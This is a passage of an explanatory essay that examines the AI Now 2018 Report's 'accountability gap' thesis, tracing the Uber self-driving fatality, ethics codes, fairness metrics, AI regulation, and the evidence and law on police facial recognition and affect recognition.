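# The AI Now 2018 Report: the accountability gap, facial recognition and affect recognition

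## What the report said in 2018 and what it meant by an accountability gap

The AI Now 2018 Report is a survey of the social harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and ways to hold someone responsible for them. The AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published it in December 2018 as the third in an annual series. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) argued that a gap was widening between the people who build and profit from AI and the people most likely to suffer from it. They called this the accountability gap and made ten recommendations for closing it. The AI Now Institute's *Let's begin with better regulation, protecting workers* (2018), the post that launched the report, posed the underlying question of who is responsible when AI systems harm us.

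The report lists ten authors. Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, who had founded the institute and led it, also worked for companies the report criticised, Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. The institute's web page cites the report as Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, and adds an eleventh name, Amba Kak.

The AI Now 2018 Report reviewed a year of journalism, court cases and scholarship, with more than 230 endnotes, but included no original experiments. It concentrated on the United States because that was where the institute had its expertise. Its figures on errors in Amazon's Rekognition face-matching software came from a civil liberties group, and its criticism of the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of emotion came from other psychologists. Its argument therefore depends on the quality of the reporting it cites, some of which was only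 a few weeks old at publication. The report used "AI" very broadly, for anything from early rule-based programs to deep neural networks, so the term covered both self-driving cars and a formula that sets a disabled person's hours of home care. It called software like the formula an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or guides a decision about a person.

### The scandals of 2018

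The best-known scandal of the year concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Whittaker and colleagues described it as seeking to manipulate national elections in the US and the UK. The claim about the UK now looks doubtful. In October 2020 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), closed a three-year investigation and concluded that the firm had taken no part in the referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early enquiries about the membership data of one party, UKIP. The firm had mostly used standard, freely available software. Its predictions about people's personalities and politics were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and some of its staff doubted their bosses' public claims.

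The data harvesting did happen, though. About 300,000 people used a personality quiz app on Facebook, which also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all by Facebook's estimate. Cambridge Analytica ended up with data on about 30 million US voters. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of it, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish which data went into which campaign. In *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, Cobbe (2020) argued that the consultancy had become a distraction from Facebook's own power. That reading fits the accountability thesis better than the original story did, because nearly all of those 87 million people had never used the app.

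That year, critics also accused Facebook of inciting ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Journalists found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered its risk assessment tool so that it recommended "detain" for every immigrant in custody. Officials had made a policy choice, but the software presented it as an assessment of each person.

### The ten recommendations

In shortened form, the authors asked for the following:

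1. Governments should give the agencies already responsible for each field, such as health or aviation, the power to oversee and audit AI there. This is sector-specific regulation.
2. Governments should strictly regulate facial recognition (software that matches a face to a stored image to identify someone or confirm an identity) and affect recognition (software that claims to infer emotion, personality or intent from a face). Communities should be able to refuse both.
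3. Companies should go beyond ethics guidelines, with employees on the board, outside ethics boards, and independent experts who can audit systems and publish the results.
4. Vendors should waive trade secrecy, the legal protection for confidential business information, when they sell to government.
5. Companies should protect conscientious objectors, whistleblowers and employees who organise.
6. Consumer protection agencies should apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products.
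7. Companies should end discrimination within their workplaces as well as hire more widely.
8. Audits should cover the whole supply chain of a system, including its data, its energy use and the low-paid workers who label data and moderate content.
9. Litigation, labour organising and community participation need more money.
10. University AI programmes should expand beyond computer science and engineering.

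Recommendations 3, 5 and 7 largely depend on companies agreeing to restrain themselves, and the AI Now 2018 Report elsewhere gives long reasons for doubting that they will. Recommendation 4 depends less on their willingness, because a government can refuse to buy from a vendor that will not sign.

### How the gap arises

Whittaker and colleagues name five causes of the accountability gap. There is little regulation, so many systems reach the public without any outside check. Few companies can build AI at scale, and they operate worldwide. Governance inside the companies is too weak to hold anyone to account. The companies have far more power than the people they serve, and those most exposed to harm often can't afford to go to court. A cultural divide also separates the engineers from the diverse populations their systems are used on.

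Secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can rarely examine the training data (the examples from which a system learns), the code, or the business decisions that shaped the design. Without that information, an injured person may be unable to show what went wrong, let alone whose decision caused it. Pressure to move fast adds to the problem, since researchers gain by publishing first and product teams "launch and iterate", releasing early and fixing later. Developers assume that the legal and policy departments will deal with the social questions, so the people who create a risk are not responsible for thinking about it.

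This is a plausible account of how harm can go unanswered. It is less convincing as evidence that the gap was *growing*, because the AI Now 2018 Report doesn't measure the gap or give an earlier baseline. A run of scandals in one year could also mean that journalists had started looking harder.

### The Uber death in Arizona

The report's clearest example of an accountability gap is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

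Whittaker and colleagues pointed to Uber's decision to disable the car's automatic emergency braking. They also blamed Arizona, which had tolerated driverless testing since 2015. In early 2018 the state formally allowed cars with nobody behind the wheel, without settling who would be liable for a crash. They quoted the *Phoenix New Times*: "If something goes wrong, well, there's no plan for that yet." Blame then fell on the safety driver, while Uber, in their view, suffered no serious consequences.

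Defenders of testing self-driving cars usually argue that human drivers kill many people too, so an occasional death should be seen in proportion. In response, the AI Now 2018 Report focused more on liability than on statistics. The law treats human drivers and machines differently, and an accident involving both may fit neither set of rules.

The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, gave a fuller account a year later in its crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, although Whittaker and colleagues had written that the car failed to "see" her. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before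 impact, it could no longer avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to lessen a crash it couldn't avoid, and relied on the safety driver instead. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have served as a backup, while the experimental software was driving.

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the footage, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision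 to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

The criminal case took five years. The Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had once partnered with Uber, according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In March 2019 the Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", according to a letter quoted in Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Meyer (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to an undesignated felony, which a court can later reduce to a misdemeanour, according to the *Arizona State Law Journal* article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles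 Levels*. The offence was endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer told the court that such a crash had been bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

"No serious consequences" was too strong, because Uber paid a settlement and the governor barred it from testing in Arizona. When Uber resumed testing elsewhere, it restored the second crew member and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. But the only person convicted was the employee whose job Uber's decisions had made harder, which is close to what the AI Now 2018 Report meant by an accountability gap.

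### Ethics codes

Even if the gap is real, new law may not be the right way to close it. Many companies in 2018 preferred to write ethical principles, and there is a decent case for that. Engineers know their systems better than legislators do, a company can change its rules in weeks, and principles can cover products that no law yet mentions. That June, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance programme, Google published seven principles and a list of applications it would not pursue. Microsoft, Facebook and Axon, which makes police body cameras, set up ethics boards, advisers or teams.

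Whittaker and colleagues grant that ethics codes give people a shared language for arguing about social and political concerns, teach staff about particular risks, and set standards against which anyone can later judge a company's conduct. Their complaint is about enforcement. An outsider can compare a decision with the principles after the fact, but cannot see how the company reached it or have it reversed. Codes may also lead governments to think that binding rules are unnecessary.

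The AI Now 2018 Report cites an experiment in which researchers told engineers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, when making decisions. The instruction had "no observed effect" compared with a control group. The finding is useful but narrow, because the experiment tested the effect of reminding engineers of a code, not of enforcing one by, for example, blocking a product launch that breached it. The same researchers found that accounts of real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, may prompt more reflection.

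The report's other evidence is Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was quietly developing for the Chinese market. Google's principles ruled out technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of human rights, and human rights organisations said Dragonfly was such a technology. Google's chief executive called the project "exploratory", and when the report appeared in December 2018 the company had neither cancelled it nor explained how it fitted the principles. Google had written the rule and was the only judge of whether it had broken it, which supports the report's complaint. The episode also supports the report's concession, because the principles gave critics a standard to hold the company to, and more than 700 employees publicly signed a letter calling for the project's cancellation.

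### Fairness tools

Another response was software for detecting or reducing bias, which IBM, Google, Microsoft and Facebook all announced or released in 2018. The best argument for such tools is in the report itself, which is that discrimination by an automated system often shows up only as a pattern across many cases. No single victim can see that pattern, so someone has to count the cases to find it.

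It is difficult to decide what counts as fair. Anti-classification treats a model as fair if it doesn't use protected traits such as race or sex. But women reoffend less often than men in many places, so a tool that ignores sex tends to overstate their risk, and judges may treat them too harshly as a result. Classification parity requires equal error rates across groups. Calibration requires that, among defendants with the same risk score, the same share of each group goes on to reoffend.

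Whittaker and colleagues cite mathematical proofs, by Jon Kleinberg and Alexandra Chouldechova among others, that calibration and equal error rates usually cannot both hold. A tool is calibrated if, for example, in each of the groups being compared, 80% of the people it rates high risk reoffend and 20% of those it rates low risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
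| People rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 320 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

A harmless person in group A is more than three times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B. The designer can even out these errors, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, but then a rating no longer means the same thing in both groups. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as when the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

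The tools can still be useful, and the AI Now 2018 Report says that such measures can inform a debate about goals. But the proofs show that somebody must choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and software cannot make that choice legitimate. The report also argues that even an unbiased tool can serve an unjust purpose, as when police use an accurate crime forecast to harass communities of color. Attempts to remove bias can also fail. Amazon built an experimental hiring tool that learned from the company's past hiring and marked down résumés containing the word "woman". Engineers adjusted how it treated such terms, but this did not solve the problem, and Amazon scrapped the tool.

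### One AI law or many agencies

People who accept the need for binding rules still disagree about who should write them. Some favor a single AI law or a single regulator because the same software is used in many sectors. If a vendor sells one product to hospitals, schools and police forces, three agencies may each examine only part of the problem, or each may assume that another is handling it. Technical expertise is also scarce and easier to gather in one place.

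Whittaker and colleagues argued that a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme would lack knowledge of each field, since health, education, criminal justice and welfare each have their own hazards and legal history. They offered as models two US agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety.

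NHTSA was an awkward choice. The NTSB found in 2019 that it had no safety standards for automated driving and no procedure for assessing it. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports on themselves, but did not require the reports or publicly evaluate them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make the reports compulsory and to review them. In July 2026 the federal government was still working on new safety requirements for autonomous vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). One planned NHTSA rule, listed on a website of the Office of Management and Budget, would begin by asking for public comment on how to measure the safety of automated driving. Whittaker and colleagues had asked governments to expand the powers of such agencies. But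 the NTSB's impression in 2019 was that NHTSA did not intend to set standards for the time being, in which case extra powers would have made little difference.

The European Union chose a general law, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It bans a short list of practices, places heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. General-purpose models have separate rules. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the penalties for breaching them since August 2025, but the EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties to December 2027. The Act is also partly sectoral, because much of its high-risk list is organised by field, including employment, education and policing. This general law has produced enforceable bans on some uses of AI, which the sectoral model the report favoured had not done for driverless cars. The delays affect the detailed duties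 for particular fields, where Whittaker and colleagues expected a general approach to struggle.

The United States has no equivalent law. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to security testing of their AI systems before release, partly by independent experts. The AI Now 2018 Report had asked for more in its third recommendation, which called for outside experts who could audit systems and publish what they found. Because the commitments are voluntary, they also depend on the kind of trust in companies that the report treated as misplaced.

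## Facial recognition: strict limits, a ban, or use under rules

The AI Now 2018 Report preferred to regulate AI field by field, but it made an exception for facial recognition and called for national laws. Whittaker and colleagues gave two reasons. People can hardly change their faces, so they cannot easily opt out. Also, once software has identified a face, its operator can link it to other records, such as a credit score or a criminal history.

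The AI Now 2018 Report calls for facial recognition laws that require strong oversight, clear limits and public transparency. It says that notice alone is not enough, sets a high bar for consent, and opposes any links between private and government databases. It also says communities should be the "final arbiters" of whether the technology is used on them, in a shop or on the street.

Part of the report came close to calling for a moratorium, a halt until better rules exist. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that, given the evidence in 2018, policymakers should not fund or promote facial recognition systems in public spaces. The institute had also joined the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than 30 other groups in asking Amazon to stop selling its software to government agencies. But under the recommendation, a community could keep refusing the technology even after legislators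 were satisfied with the rules, when a moratorium would end. The recommendation doesn't specify who counts as the community or how it would decide.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, wanted facial recognition banned. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, they called the technology "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". Cameras can read a face from far away, unlike a fingerprint, and governments already hold the names and faces of law-abiding people in driving licence records, as Hartzog argued in Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. Hartzog's later paper, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, added that even harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology, which makes mass surveillance harder to resist.

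Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued against government use in *Massachusetts Should Ban Face Recognition Technology* (2018). Crockford pointed out that police can follow one person for a few days at great cost, but face tracking lets them follow everyone, even retroactively, and list everybody at a protest with one click. This objection would stand even if the software "worked" perfectly. By 2020, however, Crockford was campaigning for a moratorium on government use until regulations were in place, according to WGBH's *The ACLU of Massachusetts Wants to Ban Facial Recognition Technology for Now* (2020).

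Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, shared the fear of mass surveillance but thought that law could prevent it. In Microsoft's *Facial recognition*, published in December 2018, he proposed that vendors be required to allow independent testing and that qualified people review results before any decision with serious consequences. Police would need a court order to track specified individuals in public, except in emergencies. Shops would have to post a conspicuous notice, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented. Whittaker and colleagues had rejected this form of consent as too weak.

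The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-backed think tank, put more weight on the benefits. Its *Coalition Letter to Congress* (2019), signed by 39 organisations and individuals including ITIF and several vendors, opposed bans and recommended testing standards, guidance and training. ITIF's best argument is that a ban could leave police relying on a worse method. People are often bad at recognising strangers, particularly those of another race, as its *Banning Facial Recognition Will Not Advance Efforts at Police Reform* (2020) pointed out.

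### The Rekognition test

Much of the 2018 argument about accuracy concerned one experiment, which cost $12.33. The ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, as Snow reported in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (2018).

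Whittaker and colleagues misreported the result as "an error rate of nearly 40%" for non-white members and 5% for white members. Snow had written that people of colour accounted for nearly 40% of the false matches, although they made up only 20% of Congress. The 5% may be the overall rate, which was just over 5% according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*.

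Members of colour made up nearly 40% of the 28 false matches, or 11 people, and a fifth of the 535 members, or 107. The correct rates of false matches are therefore about 10% for members of colour (11 of 107) and 4% for white members (17 of 428). If the errors had been random, the chance of 11 or more falling on members of colour would have been under 2%. So the test suggests bias, but much less than the AI Now 2018 Report implied.

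Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score, and the customer chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. The ACLU had left this threshold at the default of 80%. Matt Wood, an Amazon AI executive, recommended 99% for public safety work and said that misidentifications fell to zero at that threshold, according to BGR's *Amazon's Response To Its Mugshot AI Labeling Congressmen As Criminals* (2018). The CCTV User Group reported that Amazon's rerun of the test used a larger set of 850,000 faces.

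A higher threshold also rejects more correct matches, so a false match rate of zero doesn't show how many correct matches the system missed. The ACLU (2018) added that Amazon had recommended 95% one day earlier. In 2017 Amazon and an Oregon sheriff's office had published instructions for searching arrest photos with the threshold at 85%. Amazon was probably right that a careful police force could avoid most of these errors, but it had let police choose the threshold.

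### Accuracy since 2018

Crockford also cited *Gender Shades*, a study by the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini, as showing that face surveillance algorithms misidentified one in three dark-skinned women. But the software in that study classified faces as male or female, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. Lewis (2021), in *Facial Recognition Technology*, complained that critics often confused the two.

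Better evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests matching software from many vendors. Its 2019 demographic study found that, when comparing one photo with another, many algorithms made false matches for Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white ones. The most accurate algorithms did much better. Lewis wrote that by 2021 NIST had found dramatic improvements in accuracy. In NIST's latest benchmarks, the top-ranked algorithms perform almost equally well across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, although most algorithms NIST has tested have shown some bias. A police force benefits from these improvements only if it buys one of the best algorithms, and even those are less accurate with blurry photos.

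Even when a system is accurate, a large share of its alerts can be false. Suppose that police use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people, on a crowd of 50,000. The system raises one false alert per 10,000 faces, or five in all, and correctly flags all five wanted people in the crowd. Officers who act on these ten alerts will stop the wrong person half the time. If the crowd contained only one wanted person, five of the six alerts would be false. Crockford reported that 98% of the matches in early British trials were inaccurate, which doesn't mean that the software got 98% of faces wrong.

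Live systems now do far better than the one in this example. London's Metropolitan Police reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner.

Results still depend heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and police made 173 arrests with one false alert, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct matches, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition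 cameras at London stations* (2026).

| | Faces | False alerts | Wanted people found | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50,000 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 173 arrested | under 1% |
| Stations pilot | 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The two pilots had similar rates of false alerts per face. At the stations, either almost nobody on the list walked past or the cameras missed those who did.

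Eight of the Met's ten or so false alerts in 2025 involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Chance would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time if the share were half, and about 0.04% of the time if it were a quarter. The Met could settle the matter by publishing an estimate of the ethnic mix of the crowds it scans, along with independent tests of its software at the threshold it uses.

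Better accuracy answers much of the complaint about mistaken identity, but not Crockford's complaint about power. It may even strengthen that complaint, because a system that rarely makes mistakes is better at tracking people. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial Recognition Technology* also argues that the risks to civil liberties increase as accuracy improves. The relevant evidence is about behaviour, such as whether police extend their searches from serious suspects to minor offenders and protesters, and whether people start to avoid demonstrations.

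### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The choice between banning facial recognition and regulating it also depends on whether police obey the rules. Police had already arrested three of the people now on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests after false matches when ITIF wrote in June 2020 that most concerns about the technology "remain hypothetical". *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) reported at least seven known cases. Two years later, *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance* (Yu and Wessler) named fourteen people, most of them Black.

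The fourteenth was Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. Someone in Maryland had withdrawn thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts, and a bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. A person on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike. They obtained warrants without checking where Williams had been, and she spent six months in jail.

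American police typically use the software to search a large database for an unknown suspect. It returns the most similar faces, whether or not the suspect is in the database, so a false match tends to resemble the suspect. If detectives then put the matched person in a photo line-up with people who look less like the suspect, the witness will probably choose the matched person. At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed line-ups tainted in this way. A rule that police must treat a match only as a lead and confirm it by other means can therefore fail even when they follow it, because the match has influenced the confirmation.

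Detroit accepted a tighter rule to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, one of three people on the ACLU's list who were arrested by Detroit police. Officers there can no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has a similar protection in state law. The list has no Detroit arrest after February 2023, which is encouraging, but such cases are so rare, and come to light so slowly, that their absence doesn't show that the rule works.

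Courts are also beginning to impose limits. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Osorio alleges that the force's own policy already allowed officers to use facial recognition matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case continues.

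The ACLU's count is certainly too low, since Osorio is not on it and police do not always disclose that they used the software. It also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows the total number of searches. New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 between 2016 and 2019, according to Ban the Scan's *Your face is not a serial number*. If police had to log every search and tell defendants about it, researchers could compare wrongful arrests before and after a new rule and test ITIF's claim that the software makes fewer mistakes than people.

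### The Croydon pilot

Figures from Croydon are more encouraging for supporters of use under rules. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two places on the high street. It switched them on only when officers were present, and made an arrest every 35 minutes. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

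The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The Met published no figure for a similar area without cameras. It had chosen Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and areas with unusually high crime often improve anyway. Extra officers on the street may also have deterred offenders, or crime may have moved elsewhere.

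The Met was also using facial recognition in Croydon during the previous year. It had done so since at least the start of 2024, with 249 arrests by January 2026, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests represent about 100 hours of filming, or around 2% of the six months. Arresting prolific offenders could still have a lasting effect, but a fair test would need to assign cameras at random among similar hotspots and send the same number of officers to each.

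The pilot is also a poor comparison for the American cases. An officer who stops someone in Croydon can check their identity on the spot, while a detective working from a photo may be hundreds of miles from the person it seems to show. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. But officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system mistook him for his brother. They asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

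The Metropolitan Police's rules require a "bespoke, intelligence-led watchlist" for each operation. In early January 2026 the force used live facial recognition in four parts of London, Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith. Each watchlist had between 16,834 and 16,846 people, according to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Such similar sizes suggest one general list with small changes, although they don't prove it. If the force published how much the lists overlap and what the people on them are wanted for, the public could see how much this rule restrains police.

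### Laws in force

The European Union has the strictest general law on live facial recognition by police. The AI Act forbids it in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must have passed a law permitting such use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Under these rules, police could have looked for the man wanted for rape in Croydon, but not for another man the cameras found, who was wanted for voyeurism.

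In the United States, most of the law is local. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition software, according to VentureBeat's *Facial recognition policy makers debate temporary moratorium vs. permanent ban* (2019). More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions now ban police use, Yu and Wessler report. These bans are the closest equivalent to the community veto in the AI Now 2018 Report. Other places chose rules instead, and about a dozen states had laws on police use by March 2024, according to BC Law Magazine's *Face Off over Facial Recognition* (2024). Massachusetts, where Crockford had wanted a ban, required police to get a judge's permission for a search and have a state or federal agency run it.

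In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd, some companies also voluntarily pledged not to sell the software to US police until Congress regulated it. Amazon announced a one-year pause, the subject of ITIF's *Amazon Bans Police Use of Its Face Recognition for a Year* (2020). Congress did not pass the law the companies had asked for.

Few places restrict businesses' use of facial recognition. In April 2021, Portland, Oregon, was the only US city with a ban on both public and private use, according to Common Dreams (2021). A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to obtain consent, an approach that EFF, a digital rights group, prefers to a ban. In May 2026 Erie County, New York, which includes Buffalo, banned businesses from collecting or using face scans, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day, according to Maung's *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition*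 (2026). The law exempts government agencies, but it may still limit official surveillance by stopping shops from building databases that some residents feared immigration authorities would obtain. Whittaker and colleagues wanted to forbid this kind of link between private databases and government.

Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition, so police rely on general law and their own policies. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost in April 2026, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. The judges considered whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough to justify interfering with people's rights. Page (2026) argued in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions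 unanswered.

### Proposals

In September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a moratorium bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. New York State and New York City are considering bans that would cover government, landlords and businesses open to the public.

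The British government announced its plan in November 2026, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new law would allow police to use facial recognition only when it is proportionate and officers believe that wanted people could be in the area. An independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The plan also includes legal codes for police and for businesses, and independent tests for bias. It is stricter than the present system, but Smith's 2018 proposal went further in one respect by requiring a court order to track specified people.

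Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans. The Met also plans to put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*), so they will probably be filming before Parliament passes the law.

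## Affect recognition: whether a face shows what a person feels

The second recommendation of the AI Now 2018 Report covers both facial recognition and affect recognition. Affect recognition is much harder to check, because no document can prove that someone was not angry, bored or lying, whereas an identity card can usually prove that facial recognition picked out the wrong person. Whittaker and colleagues also had a more basic objection, that vendors had no robust scientific evidence for their claims about affect recognition.

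To build an affect recognition system, a developer gathers photos or video clips of faces, and people label each one with a word such as "anger" or "surprise". A model learns which patterns in the images go with which words, then predicts the word the labellers would probably have chosen for a new face. Usually nobody has asked the people in the pictures how they felt, so the model learns how faces look to the labellers. The vendor then presents the predicted word as the person's feeling, personality trait or intention.

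Affect recognition combines three separate claims: that software can classify a facial movement, such as a lowered brow; that the movement reveals an emotion, such as anger; and that the emotion predicts conduct, such as poor work or guilt. A product that judges job applicants by their feelings works only if all three are true.

Critics mostly do not dispute that software can detect facial movements. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her co-authors accept that it might, but deny that it detects what the movements mean, according to Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science*. Researchers commonly describe the movements with the Facial Action Coding System, a 1978 catalogue of what each facial muscle visibly does. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of 55 studies, notes that the catalogue contains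 no emotion labels. Researchers need additional rules to infer feelings from the movements, and the review found that they applied such rules inconsistently.

### AI Now's case

The psychologist Paul Ekman helped create the catalogue. He held that there are a few basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and that people everywhere show them with the same facial expressions. Whittaker and colleagues wrote that AI researchers took this theory as fact, although many psychologists and anthropologists had found it unsound. They cited Barrett, who thinks the categories are too rigid, and said that context and culture shape expressions more than Ekman believed.

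The AI Now 2018 Report also compared affect recognition to physiognomy, the old belief that facial features reveal character, which became a tool of scientific racism in the nineteenth century. The comparison fits some products better than others. In The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning*, Crawford named the company Faception, which claimed it could detect a terrorist from a face, and that is almost exactly physiognomy. Crawford also cited HireVue, which recorded job applicants and used their "micro-expressions", very brief facial movements, to predict whether they would be good employees. The claim that software can recognize sadness from a passing frown is more modest, and the history of physiognomy can't show whether it is true.

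Whittaker and colleagues gave the example of the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, which had looked at a classroom system based on Microsoft's face and emotion software. A webcam filmed the students, the software predicted their emotions, and the teacher saw an overview and could adjust the lesson. Whittaker and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had told the students about the system. They asked what a teacher should do if the software labelled some students "happy" and others "angry", and how a student could contest a label.

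The hardest question to answer is how someone could contest a reading. A student might insist that she was concentrating and not angry, but vendors sell the software on its ability to detect what people don't say, so her own account, the best evidence she has, counts for little. A person in authority who claims to know someone's mind better than they do can treat disagreement as a symptom. Whittaker and colleagues recalled that in the 1960s psychiatrists diagnosed Black people with schizophrenia for supporting the civil rights movement.

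### The case for reading faces

Ekman's defenders think his critics overstate their case. The psychologist Dacher Keltner co-wrote a reply to Barrett that described a study in which people in rural India and the United States said in their own words what certain faces expressed. Their answers agreed across the two countries. According to the reply, Barrett's contrary evidence came from other expressions, which the theory had never predicted to be universal.

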